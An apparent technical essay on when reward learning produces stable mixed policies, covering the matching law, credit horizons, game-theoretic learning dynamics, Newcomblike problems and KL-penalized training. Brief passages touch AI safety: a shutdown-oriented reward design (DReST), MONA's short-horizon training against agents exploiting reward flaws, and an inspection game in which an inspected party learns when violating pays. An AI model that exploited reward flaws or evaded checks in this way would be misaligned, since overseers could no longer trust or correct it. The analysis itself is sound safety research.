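Sakai and Fukai prove a more general result, which applies to any algorithm that ignores how past choices affect present payoffs. Let pₐ be the probability of choosing option a and rₐ its average payoff per choice. The agent's average reward is the sum of pₐrₐ over all options. If w is a parameter of the policy, the gradient of the average reward is

Σ rₐ × (dpₐ/dw) + Σ pₐ × (drₐ/dw).

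The first sum is the effect of moving choices between options while their payoffs stay the same. The second is the effect of the policy change on the payoffs. An agent can maximize reward only if the two sums add up to zero.

Dropping the second sum leaves only the first. The probabilities add up to one, so raising one means lowering others. If two options in use paid different amounts per choice, moving some probability from the worse one to the better one would make the first sum positive. The first sum can therefore be zero for every possible change only if all the options in use pay the same per choice, which is the matching law. The proof assumes that the policy's parameters can shift the choice probabilities in any direction.

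In the two-option example, if we use p as the parameter, the first sum is 0.6 − 0.8p and the second is −0.2 − 0.8p. REINFORCE estimates the first from the current choice and the second from the previous one. At the matching mixture the first sum is zero and the second is −0.8, so choosing option 1 one percentage point less often would raise the average reward by about 0.008. An agent that ignores the second sum gets no signal to make that change. With fixed payoffs the second sum is always zero, so ignoring it makes no difference.

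*Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game* (Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung, 2009) models the same situation as a game between an agent's successive "selves." Each self makes one choice, can't see the earlier choices and cares only about its own reward. If all the selves choose option 1 with probability p = 0.25, option 1 gives a reward of 0.75 and option 2 gives 0.35, so any single self would do better by choosing option 1. When they all respond this way, they end up at p = 0.75 and get 0.25 each. The paper compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse than if they had cooperated.

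Their model of addiction works the same way. The more often someone has taken the drug recently, the less they enjoy both the drug and everything else. With the paper's numbers, someone who never takes the drug gets an average reward of 0.50. The best mixture, taking it on 20% of days, gives 0.52, while the matching mixture, taking it on 80% of days, gives only 0.34. Never taking the drug also satisfies the matching law, since only one option is in use, but it isn't an equilibrium because the first dose would give a reward of 0.9. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people and animals settle only on the matching behaviors that are equilibria.

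People may act as if they forget their past choices or ignore the future because they can't work out how their past choices affect later rewards. In one experiment the paper discusses, rewards depended on the last 40 choices, which gives about a trillion possible histories. When researchers told people how their choices could affect later rewards, they moved toward maximizing.

### Actor-critic methods and Q-learning

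An actor-critic method has an actor, which chooses between options according to their scores, and a critic, which estimates the average reward. The actor learns as in REINFORCE, with the critic's estimate as its baseline. The scores have no fixed relationship to the rewards. They keep changing on average as long as one option in use yields more reward per choice than another, so the actor can settle on a mixture only when the options in it yield equal reward per choice. In Sakai and Fukai's simulations of the two-option task, an actor-critic agent without memory ended in matching, as did melioration and a rule that adjusts the choice probabilities without a critic.

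Q-learning instead uses the scores as estimates of each option's average reward. Once the estimates are accurate, they stop changing on average, even if they are unequal. Sakai and Fukai's agent turned its estimates into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which the log-odds equal the difference between the estimates times a constant. If the estimates are equal, the log-odds are zero and the agent splits its choices evenly. At a 75/25 mixture the two options give equal average rewards, so accurate estimates would be equal and the agent can't settle there.

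With a constant of 4 and small learning steps, the Q-learning agent would settle on choosing option 1 about 61% of the time. At that point option 1 yields about 0.39 and option 2 about 0.28, and four times the difference gives the log-odds of a 61/39 split. At a constant of 32, the highest value in the simulations, the agent eventually chose only option 2. Q-learning can therefore also produce a stable mixture, but the mixture depends on the constant, which the designer chooses, and generally doesn't satisfy the matching law.

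### Agents that can see their past choices

A mixture is useful in the two-option task only because the agent can't see its previous choice. Suppose it can, and learns a separate policy for each row of the first table. After option 1, option 1 gives no reward and option 2 gives 0.2. After option 2, option 1 gives 1 and option 2 gives 0.4. The rewards within each row are fixed, so REINFORCE moves toward the better option, as it does in the light task. The agent ends up alternating and gets an average reward of 0.60, even if it credits each reward only to the current choice.

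Sakai and Fukai prove that the difference between matching and maximizing disappears when an agent can see everything in its history that affects the outcome and takes into account which situation its choice leads to. Such an agent can still get stuck on a policy that is only locally best. They also simulated a task in which rewards depended on the current choice and the two before it. An actor-critic agent that could see both earlier choices reached the highest possible average reward, 0.90, which comes from repeating the sequence 2, 2, 1, 1. Agents that could see only the last choice, or neither, earned less, even compared with the best policy available with the same limited memory.

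Memory alone doesn't guarantee maximizing. In Prelec's example, an agent that remembers its past choices but credits rewards only to its current choice would end up alternating between A and B, as it would under molecular maximizing, and earn less than it could. Loewenstein and colleagues show that an agent that can see its full history and values future rewards will generally follow a deterministic, repeating pattern.

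### Learning from covariance

Brains may match because of how connections between neurons change. *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* (Loewenstein and Seung, 2006) studies rules that change a connection's strength according to the covariance between reward and neural activity, which measures whether the two tend to be above or below their averages at the same time. One such rule changes the strength by the reward times the difference between the neuron's activity and its average activity. If above-average activity tends to coincide with larger rewards, the connection gets stronger.

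Suppose a neuron is more active when the animal chooses option 1 than when it chooses option 2, and affects the reward only through that choice. The covariance is then

p(1 − p) × (difference in payoff) × (difference in activity).

While the animal uses both options, the covariance between reward and neural activity can be zero only if the options give the same average reward. Loewenstein and Seung prove that matching is a general result of learning rules driven by this covariance, and that learning from the sum of the covariances between reward and all past activity leads to maximizing. REINFORCE has the same structure as the covariance rules, with the eligibility in place of the neuron's activity relative to its average. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* shows that covariance rules follow the replicator dynamics on average, whatever the details of the network. In one simple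 network, the rule is exactly linear reward-inaction.

A real neuron probably can't subtract an average perfectly. *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* (Loewenstein, 2008) found that a small error in the subtraction can make connections grow until they reach their limits, but the model's behavior still comes close to matching, with slight undermatching like that seen in many animals. The error also makes the model's choices more sensitive to any bias in the network toward one option.

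*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory in fruit flies. The flies chose between two odors and came close to matching. On average, a covariance rule that subtracts the expected reward predicted their choices better than a rule that subtracts nothing, although the rule without subtraction did better for some flies. The researchers then delivered rewards by directly activating dopamine neurons, which bypassed any earlier step that subtracts the expected reward. With reward probabilities of 80% and 20%, the eight flies tested no longer showed a statistically significant preference for the better odor, as a model without the subtraction had predicted. This is good evidence that flies use expected reward in learning, but comparing a few learning rules can't rule out others that also produce matching.

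### Conditions for a matching mixture

Policy-gradient training needs a frequency-dependent reward to produce a matching mixture, meaning that the reward for an action depends on how often the agent has been taking it. DReST, the reward used in the shutdown design, is frequency-dependent. An option must also become less rewarding relative to the others as the agent chooses it more. Suppose instead that option 1 gives a reward of p and option 2 gives 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent chooses option 1. An even split satisfies the matching law, but if the agent drifts to 60/40, option 1 gives 0.6 and option 2 only 0.4, so learning pushes the agent further from an even split.

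Even when payoffs depend on past choices, there may be no mix of choices at which the payoffs are equal. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous choice. Always cooperating gave a reward of 0 per round, and always defecting gave −0.5. Cooperating added 1 to an agent's reward on the next round, but defecting gave 0.5 more on the current round, however often the agent had cooperated. REINFORCE agents that credited each reward only to the current choice therefore learned to defect almost every time.

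Matching also requires a short credit horizon, and the actual horizon can be longer than the one a designer sets. Krueger and colleagues added an outer process that trained many of these agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's learning rule gave no weight to future rewards. Selection favored agents that earned more over time. It also favored agents that were currently cooperating, because they had probably cooperated on the previous round and were now benefiting from it.

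Even with no outer process, a Q-learning agent that ignored future rewards also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation. A designer who wants an agent to ignore the later effects of its choices therefore can't rely on the discount factor alone.

*MONA* (2025) proposes training agents with a one-step horizon so that they don't learn multi-step plans that exploit flaws in the reward. The reward includes an overseer's approval, which reflects an action's expected future value. If an agent trained this way faced frequency-dependent rewards and couldn't see its past choices, it could end in matching. But if the overseer correctly accounted for how each choice affects later payoffs, the approval would supply the part of the gradient that the one-step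 horizon omits and push the agent toward maximizing.

The agent must also lack access to the parts of its history that affect its payoffs. With that information, it can replace a random mixture with a fixed sequence, and the change may not show in how often it chooses each option. For example, an agent that alternates strictly between two options chooses each half the time, but its last choice predicts the next one.

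## Does a mixture survive when an opponent or predictor responds to it?

When an opponent can exploit a pattern, such as strict alternation, the best strategy in game theory is often a random mixture of actions. But two players who both learn gradually tend to circle that mixture or move away from it. The mixture can be stable if the environment instead responds immediately to the agent's current policy.

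### Matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. Even wins a point from Odd if the pennies match and loses one to Odd if they don't. A player who always shows the same side will lose to an opponent who notices. The game has one Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. At that equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half.

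Let q be Odd's probability of playing heads. Even earns 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so the advantage of heads is 4q − 2, which depends only on what Odd does. When Odd plays heads half the time, the advantage is zero and Even earns the same from every policy, including always choosing heads. Even's own reward therefore gives Even no incentive to stay at 50/50.

Changing the payoffs shows the same thing. Suppose Even gets seven points for a match on heads, while Odd still loses only one. Even's equilibrium mixture stays at 50/50, but Odd's chance of heads falls to 20%, because that mixture now makes Even indifferent between heads and tails.

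### Circling and spiraling

Under the replicator dynamics, an action's log-odds rise at a rate equal to its payoff advantage. Even's log-odds of heads therefore rise at the rate 4q − 2, and Odd's at the rate 2 − 4p.

Suppose Even starts by playing heads with probability p = 60% and Odd with probability q = 50%. Tails now pays better for Odd, so q falls. Once q is below 50%, tails also pays better for Even, so p falls. When p reaches 50%, q is 40%, so p keeps falling. The pair (p, q) then passes through (40%, 50%) and (50%, 60%) before returning to (60%, 50%). The product p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) stays constant throughout, because the logarithm of p(1 − p) changes at the rate −2(1 − 2p)(1 − 2q) and the logarithm of q(1 − q) changes at the opposite rate. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) describes the same loops as curves of constant cross entropy. A disturbance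 moves the players to a different loop, and the dynamics don't return them to the original one.

REINFORCE multiplies each player's push by p(1 − p) or q(1 − q). With very small steps, two REINFORCE learners also move in loops on average, though the loops have a slightly different shape.

The average policy over a loop is still the equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, Even's log-odds end each loop where they began, so their rate of change, 4q − 2, must average zero, and q averages one half.

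Real learning takes steps of finite size, which carry the players away from the equilibrium. Let u and v be Even's and Odd's log-odds of heads. Near the equilibrium, a step at learning rate η changes u to about u + ηv and v to about v − ηu, so the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + v², grows by a factor of 1 + η². At a learning rate of 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 steps and leaves the players 37% further from equilibrium. At 0.01, it takes about 630 steps and leaves them 3% further.

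The multiplicative weights update, the standard discrete version of the replicator dynamics, multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with that action's payoff. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that in any zero-sum game, where each player's gain is the other's loss, this update moves players away from a fully mixed equilibrium, even if the step sizes shrink over time.

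The time average can still converge. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies gradient descent with a fixed step size in two-action games like matching pennies. After a finite number of steps, at least one player is always using a pure strategy. The players' accumulated payoffs move outward by a constant distance with each rotation, and larger rotations take proportionally longer, so the number of rotations grows only with the square root of time. Each player loses a bounded amount per rotation, so the average loss per round goes to zero and the average policies approach the exact equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends the result to versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions, provided both players learn identically.

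Random sampling also causes drift. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies players who see the reward each action would have earned against the opponent's actual choice. In matching pennies with a learning rate of 0.1, each round moves a player's log-odds of playing heads up or down by 0.2. After 100 rounds, two players who started at equilibrium would typically have log-odds of around 2 in either direction, which is an 88/12 split. The paper proves that in the long run the players spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies.

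Over a long run of such a game, about 50% of the choices would be heads, even though each player was almost perfectly predictable at any given moment.

### Results for other games

Matching pennies is typical of zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyzes "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules, including the replicator dynamics, that choose the policy with the best cumulative payoff minus a penalty for extreme policies. In any two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path in continuous time returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties, and it also holds in networks of such games. Players abandon any actions that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest.

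Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved a broader result in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, for games with any number of players, zero-sum or not. Under the same family of rules, an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby policies only if it is strict, meaning that any player who deviated alone would do worse. A player who mixes at equilibrium is indifferent between at least two actions and would lose nothing by switching to one of them, so no mixed equilibrium is strict.

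Their argument is about a set of nearby starting points, each described by the cumulative payoff of every action. For a mixture to attract them, the set would have to shrink toward a single point. But the dynamics keep its volume constant, because the payoff of each of a player's actions depends on what the others do and not on that player's own mixture. A mixed equilibrium in a game of this kind is therefore never stable in the sense used here.

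Some mixed equilibria are easier to learn than others. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies players who move gradually toward a softened best response, which gives better actions higher probability but never chooses one for certain. Players who start near an equilibrium like the one in matching pennies converge to a close approximation of it if their learning rate is low enough. But suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and want to choose the same one. It is an equilibrium for each to choose left half the time, but if one driver starts choosing left more often, the other gains by doing the same. Players stay near an equilibrium like this only if the softening is strong. So and Ma prove that, roughly, the mixed equilibria that learning can robustly reach are those where the players could not all gain by changing their strategies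 together.

### Making current play converge

One fix is to penalize each player for moving away from an even split. In matching pennies, an entropy term of strength τ subtracts τ times a player's log-odds u from its push v, so a step with learning rate η changes u to u + η(v − τu). With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 3% per step instead of growing by 1%. If τ is below about half of η, play still spirals outward. In less symmetric games, the penalty also moves the point where play settles away from the exact equilibrium.

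With optimistic updates, each player acts on a forecast of the next payoff difference, and no penalty is needed. The forecast is twice the latest difference minus the one before. This corrects for the opponent's movement, and in the same example the squared distance shrinks by 1% per step. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) showed that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights makes the players' current policies converge in zero-sum games. However, *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds the reverse in coordination games like the drivers' choice, where the optimistic version spreads nearby starting points apart and the ordinary version draws them together. The best achievable convergence speed isn't fully understood even for two-player zero-sum games, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

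These calculations assume that each player knows the average payoff of every action. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) studied players who see only their own rewards, and proved that making current play converge is then slower than making average play converge. Halving the typical error takes about 16 times as many rounds for current play and about 4 times as many for average play.

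The slowdown occurs because, as one player approaches its equilibrium mixture, the second player's actions yield almost the same reward, so the second player can hardly tell which mixture to use. Fiegel and colleagues match the best possible rate with a strongly regularized algorithm. They also note that averaging past policies, the traditional alternative, is difficult when the policies are neural networks. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) recovers the faster rate for current play by letting players see each other's actions.

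### Hawks and doves

Mixtures do better when an agent's own policy affects the payoffs of its actions. The hawk-dove game is a standard model of animals competing for food or territory. Suppose the prize is worth 4. A hawk takes it from a dove, two doves average 2 each, and two hawks fight and average −3 each because of injuries. If a fraction h of the population plays hawk, a hawk averages 4 − 7h and a dove averages 2 − 2h.

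The advantage of playing hawk is 2 − 5h, which is zero at h = 0.4. If hawks increase to 50%, they average 0.5 while doves average 1, so the hawks' share falls. If hawks drop to 30%, they average 1.9 while doves average 1.4, so their share rises. The mixture is stable because hawks become less successful as they become more common. It is also stable for a single agent that trains against copies of its current policy, if the agent learns in small steps and ignores how its own changes affect its copies.

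The theorem of Flokas and colleagues doesn't apply here, because changing the agent's policy also changes its opponents' policy. If two separate agents learn the same game against each other, the mixture is unstable. Suppose the first agent plays hawk slightly more than 40% of the time. The second then does better by playing dove, which increases the first agent's reward for playing hawk. Eventually one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove.

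The stable mixture isn't the best policy for the population. Agents average 1.2 at h = 0.4, but would average 2 if nobody played hawk. An agent that accounted for its effect on its copies would stop playing hawk, just as a longer credit horizon moves an agent from matching toward maximizing.

### The inspection game

Suppose an inspector checks a random fraction c of another party's work, and that party breaks the rules a fraction v of the time. The other party gains 1 point from an undetected violation, loses 9 from a detected one, and gets 0 for complying, so violating gains it 1 − 10c points on average. The inspector loses 1 point for each check and 5 for each unchecked violation, so checking gains it 5v − 1 points on average. At equilibrium, the inspector checks 10% of the time and the other party violates 20% of the time.

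The table shows what happens when the inspected party learns from its reward.

| How the inspector behaves | Result |
|---|---|
| Learns gradually from its own reward | Checks and violations rise and fall in cycles |
| Always checks 5% of the time | The other party learns to always violate |
| Always checks 10% of the time | Violating and complying tie, so v drifts |
| Always checks 15% of the time | Violations die out |
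| Checks at half the recent violation rate | Violations settle at 20% |

The cycles have the same cause as in matching pennies. Frequent checks reduce violations until checking is no longer worthwhile. Checks then become rare, and violations increase again.

The last row is closer to hawk-dove. Once the checking rate has adjusted, the payoff from violating is 1 − 5v, so it falls as violations become more common. This rule ties the level of checking to the violation rate, whereas a learning inspector keeps increasing its checks as long as violations are above 20%. But the mixture that the rule stabilizes includes violations. Even an inspected party that understood how its violations affected later checks would violate 10% of the time, because that rate maximizes v(1 − 5v).

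In this example, an inspector who wants full compliance should keep the checking rate fixed above 10%. The inspector's mixture then lasts only because the inspector isn't being trained. If it learned from its own reward, it would learn to stop checking, because once violations had stopped, each check would lower its reward by 1 without preventing any loss.

### Environments that respond to the policy

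Some environments respond to an agent's expected behavior before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that these cars avoid risks, they cut the cars off more often, so a careful policy works less well than a few careful test trips would suggest.

Bell and colleagues study value-based agents, such as Q-learning agents, that increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated reward. They prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action the agent takes under it has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Otherwise the estimates would eventually show that another action was better, and the agent would change its policy.

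A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible prize. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the visible prize. In Bell and colleagues' version, if the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the average reward is 10p for taking the box alone and 10p + 5 for taking both. Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is, so it is the only ratifiable policy. But an agent that always takes both gets 5, which is less than the 10 it would get by always taking only the closed box.

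In another problem, Death in Damascus, the best policy is a mixture. An agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it dies if Death is in the city it chooses. Death knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its random choice, and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Surviving has a value of 10, and dying has a value of 0. If the agent stays with probability d, the expected value is 10(1 − d) when it stays and 10d when it flees, so the policy's expected value is 20d(1 − d). This is 0 for either pure policy and 5 for an even split.

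The even split is also the only ratifiable policy. At d = 0.8, staying gives a reward of 2 and fleeing gives 8, so REINFORCE pushes the agent back toward an even split. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average gap from the even split after a small disturbance halves in about 27 trials. The payoffs resemble those of matching pennies with the agent as Odd, where the players circle the mixture because Even learns gradually. Here the mixture is stable because Death responds to the current policy at once.

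Even so, not every learning rule can find this mixture. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except in a small fraction of trials, when it explores. It can't converge in Death in Damascus because it never chooses the two cities with equal probability. It stays mostly in one city until its estimate for that city falls below its estimate for the other, then switches. Over time it may visit each city equally often, but if it explores in 1% of trials, Death nearly always finds it and its reward averages only about 0.2 per trial.

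A softmax agent can do better. When its temperature setting is low, small differences between its estimates become strong preferences. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version where the agent gets 5 when Death finds it in Aleppo, which makes fleeing two thirds of the time both ratifiable and optimal. The agent converged reliably if its temperature fell slowly enough. Its success rate changed sharply around the schedule where temperature falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. Errors in an average shrink at about that rate, so a temperature that falls faster probably turns chance errors into strong preferences.

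With three or more actions, an agent may not settle on a stable mixture even if its temperature falls slowly and the environment responds immediately to its policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even three-way split, and prove that softmax agents whose temperature falls to zero will almost surely not converge in it. They conjecture the same for rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the agent's own probabilities, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, and their simulations support this.

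Agents can avoid the restriction to ratifiable policies by evaluating whole policies instead of single actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built agents that choose the policy with the best worst-case expected reward from a list that includes random ones. In a version of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, their agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which was optimal for the payoffs they used. They report that the approach is also optimal in Death in Damascus.

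The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn in these problems. Its worst-case expected reward was therefore the same as its ordinary expected reward, and any agent that compared whole policies by expected reward would make the same choices. The result is good evidence that planning over policies can find a useful mixture, but it doesn't test whether reward training would keep one.

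## Which training objectives make a mixture the best policy?

When payoffs are fixed and unequal, the best policy for reward alone is to take the best option every time. Developers can make a mixture the best policy by adding a term to the training objective. The most common is the KL penalty, which lowers a policy's score for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reward training. Further training on the same objective then moves the agent back toward the mixture. But at the penalty strengths developers often use, an agent following the mixture may almost never take the less favored action.

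### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its reference. It is the average, over the actions the policy takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability. The training objective is the average reward minus b times this divergence, where b is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two actions pay r₁ and r₂. The policy takes them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the reference policy with probabilities m₁ and m₂. Shifting a little probability from action 2 to action 1 changes the average reward by r₁ − r₂ per unit shifted, and changes the penalty by b × [log(p₁/m₁) − log(p₂/m₂)]. At the best policy these two effects cancel, so

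log(p₁/p₂) = log(m₁/m₂) + (r₁ − r₂)/b.

The best policy's log-odds between two actions equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by b. With more than two actions, the same equation holds for every pair, so each action's probability is proportional to m × exp(r/b), where m is the action's probability under the reference and r is its reward.

An entropy bonus adds b times the policy's entropy to its reward. It is the special case of a divergence penalty in which the reference policy is uniform, because the divergence from a uniform policy is a constant minus the entropy.

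If the reference policy is evenly split and the rewards differ by 0.1, the best policy chooses the better action about 73% of the time at b = 0.1 and 99.995% of the time at b = 0.01. If the rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the reference's ratio for any b. A model that starts at 90/10 should therefore stay there, and the penalty preserves an even split only if the reference policy had one.

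The penalty also determines how the best policy divides its choices between equally good answers, which reward alone does not. In the earlier example, a model started with correct answers A and B at 40% and 20% and a wrong answer C at 40%, and training without a penalty gradually eliminated B. With a penalty of b = 0.1, the best policy gives A 66.7%, B 33.3% and C about 0.003%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as b shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers.

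The same b can affect models very differently. By Dymetman's formula, a model that starts out correct 10% of the time needs b = 0.23 for its best policy to be correct 90% of the time, while a model that starts out correct 50% of the time needs b = 0.46.

### Why the mixture is stable

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the gradient of the penalized objective always points toward reducing the divergence between the current policy and the best one. For a REINFORCE agent with two actions, the average change in log-odds is

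2ηp₁p₂ × [(r₁ − r₂) − b × (current log-odds − reference log-odds)],

where η is the learning rate. This is zero at the best policy, positive below it and negative above it. With an even reference, a reward gap of 0.1, and both b and η at 0.1, an agent that moves slightly away from 73% loses half of that distance in about 180 trials.

The pull gets weaker as b gets smaller, and noise can overwhelm it. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, with a baseline of 0.5, an even reference policy and a learning rate of 0.1. At b = 0.001, an agent that has drifted to choosing one action 90% of the time is pulled back by an average of 0.00004 in log-odds per trial, while a typical random step is about 0.03. In the long run, this agent's policy would be nearly deterministic most of the time, even though an even split is its best policy. A lower learning rate would reduce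 the noise relative to the pull.

The reference policy also has to stay fixed. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which the target depends on the current model. It proves that, under a condition on how entropy varies along each update, sampling noise then lowers the model's entropy on average. This happens even if every answer gets a reward of −1, which might seem to push the model away from its most likely answers. If developers periodically replace the reference with the latest model, the penalty will start to preserve any drift that has already happened.

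### Neither probability matching nor the matching law

In the light task, left and right guesses earn average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. With an entropy bonus, the best policy guesses left 98% of the time at b = 0.1 and 60% at b = 1. This share equals the probability matcher's 70% only when b is about 0.47. Every mixture of left and right guesses in this task violates the matching law.

The law does hold if we count the penalty as part of the reward. At the best policy, r − b × log(p/m) is the same for every action. The penalty therefore works like a frequency-dependent reward, since an action yields less reward the more often the agent takes it.

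In Prelec's example and the two-option task, agents that ignored how their own policy changed their payoffs earned less than they could, but here ignoring this effect does not reduce their penalized reward. A small change in an action's probability changes its penalized payoff by −b times the proportional change in that probability. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, these effects add up to −b times the total change in probability, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. Matching and maximizing the penalized reward therefore lead to the same policy.

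### Does a penalty prevent collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common training settings specify a best policy with little diversity, so a model can lose diversity by optimizing the objective correctly. One reason is that small reward gaps have exponential effects. At b = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The other is that when correct answers earn equal rewards, the penalty never makes a rare one more likely relative to a common one.

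When answers differ in both reward and reference probability, b determines which one is more likely under the best policy. In one of their examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 has a reference probability of about 1.7%, and an answer with a reward of 1 has about 0.26%. Under the best policy, the answer with the lower reward is more likely when b is above 0.13, and the other is more likely when b is below 0.13.

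Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, applying a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both. They prove that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the best policy does too, and conclude that the penalty rules out collapse.

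Both results follow from the same formula. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives each action at least exp(−1/b) times its reference probability. That is 37% of the reference probability at b = 1, but only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of it at b = 0.01. Juneja and colleagues count any probability above zero as avoiding collapse, and acknowledge that the policy becomes greedy as the penalty shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to be likely. Their standard is more useful for a design that needs an agent to take both actions, because in practice an agent would never take an action with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴.

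GX-Chen and colleagues also asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favored before training.

Their formula doesn't fully explain this result. When the rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a model that stops giving one of the answers has moved away from it. Two likely reasons are the weak pull at small b and the advantage that the more common correct answer has while the model still makes errors.

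Their remedy, MARA, gives extra reward to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. If the reference ratio is 90/10 and b is 0.1, the rarer answer gets an extra 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, which makes an even split the best policy. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, even if it isn't the only cause of collapse.

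### When training misses the best policy

According to Dymetman, a model may also collapse because it cannot represent the best policy. In a small example, a model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last are the same. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, but the model's third digit can depend only on the second. At b = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At b = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

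The model's limitation explains why it lost most of the correct sequences, since it can use at most three of them without making errors, but not why it kept only one. Dividing its choices among 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions would be just as accurate as producing one sequence and closer to the reference, so it would score higher on the penalized objective. The gradient method failed to find that policy. Dymetman reports that a model without the limitation also collapsed when b was small, and attributes this to the steep reward gradient early in training.

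Errors in implementing the penalty can also change the result. Computing the exact divergence over all possible texts is impractical, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this and finds that only one gives the correct gradient on average. That method subtracts b times the log-ratio of the two probabilities from the reward. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the training loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty does not bring the policy back on average.

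GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, uses another of the incorrect versions. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may in effect penalize the reversed KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's actions instead of the current policy's. If the penalty were exactly the reversed KL divergence, the best policy would take each action with probability b × m/(Λ − r), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows how often the best policy takes the better of two actions when the reference policy is equally likely to take either and their rewards differ by 0.1.

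| b | Usual KL penalty | Reversed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95.2% |
| 0.001 | Almost exactly 100% | 99.5% |

With the reversed penalty, the worse action keeps a small but noticeable share of the probability even at b = 0.001. But when the rewards are equal, this penalty also just keeps the reference ratio.

### Exponential and proportional targets

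Sabes and Jordan proposed an early version of the exponential target in *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching* (1995). Their method trains a network toward probabilities proportional to exp(r/T), where the temperature T plays the same role as b when the reference is even. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't match outcome frequencies or choose actions in proportion to reward.

They wanted the mixture mainly for exploration, and recommended lowering T as performance improved. At T = 0 their rule becomes REINFORCE. In one test, a network with two specialized parts had to learn the absolute value function. Their method succeeded in all 50 trials with T held at 1. REINFORCE succeeded in 48% of its trials, and in most of its failures the network stopped using one of the parts.

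Generative flow networks are trained to produce each object with probability proportional to the reward itself. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* for problems such as designing molecules, where researchers want many good candidates to test. The network builds each object in steps, and training treats the possible sequences of steps like a system of pipes. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the flow into each finished object must equal its reward, and the flow into every intermediate point must equal the flow out.

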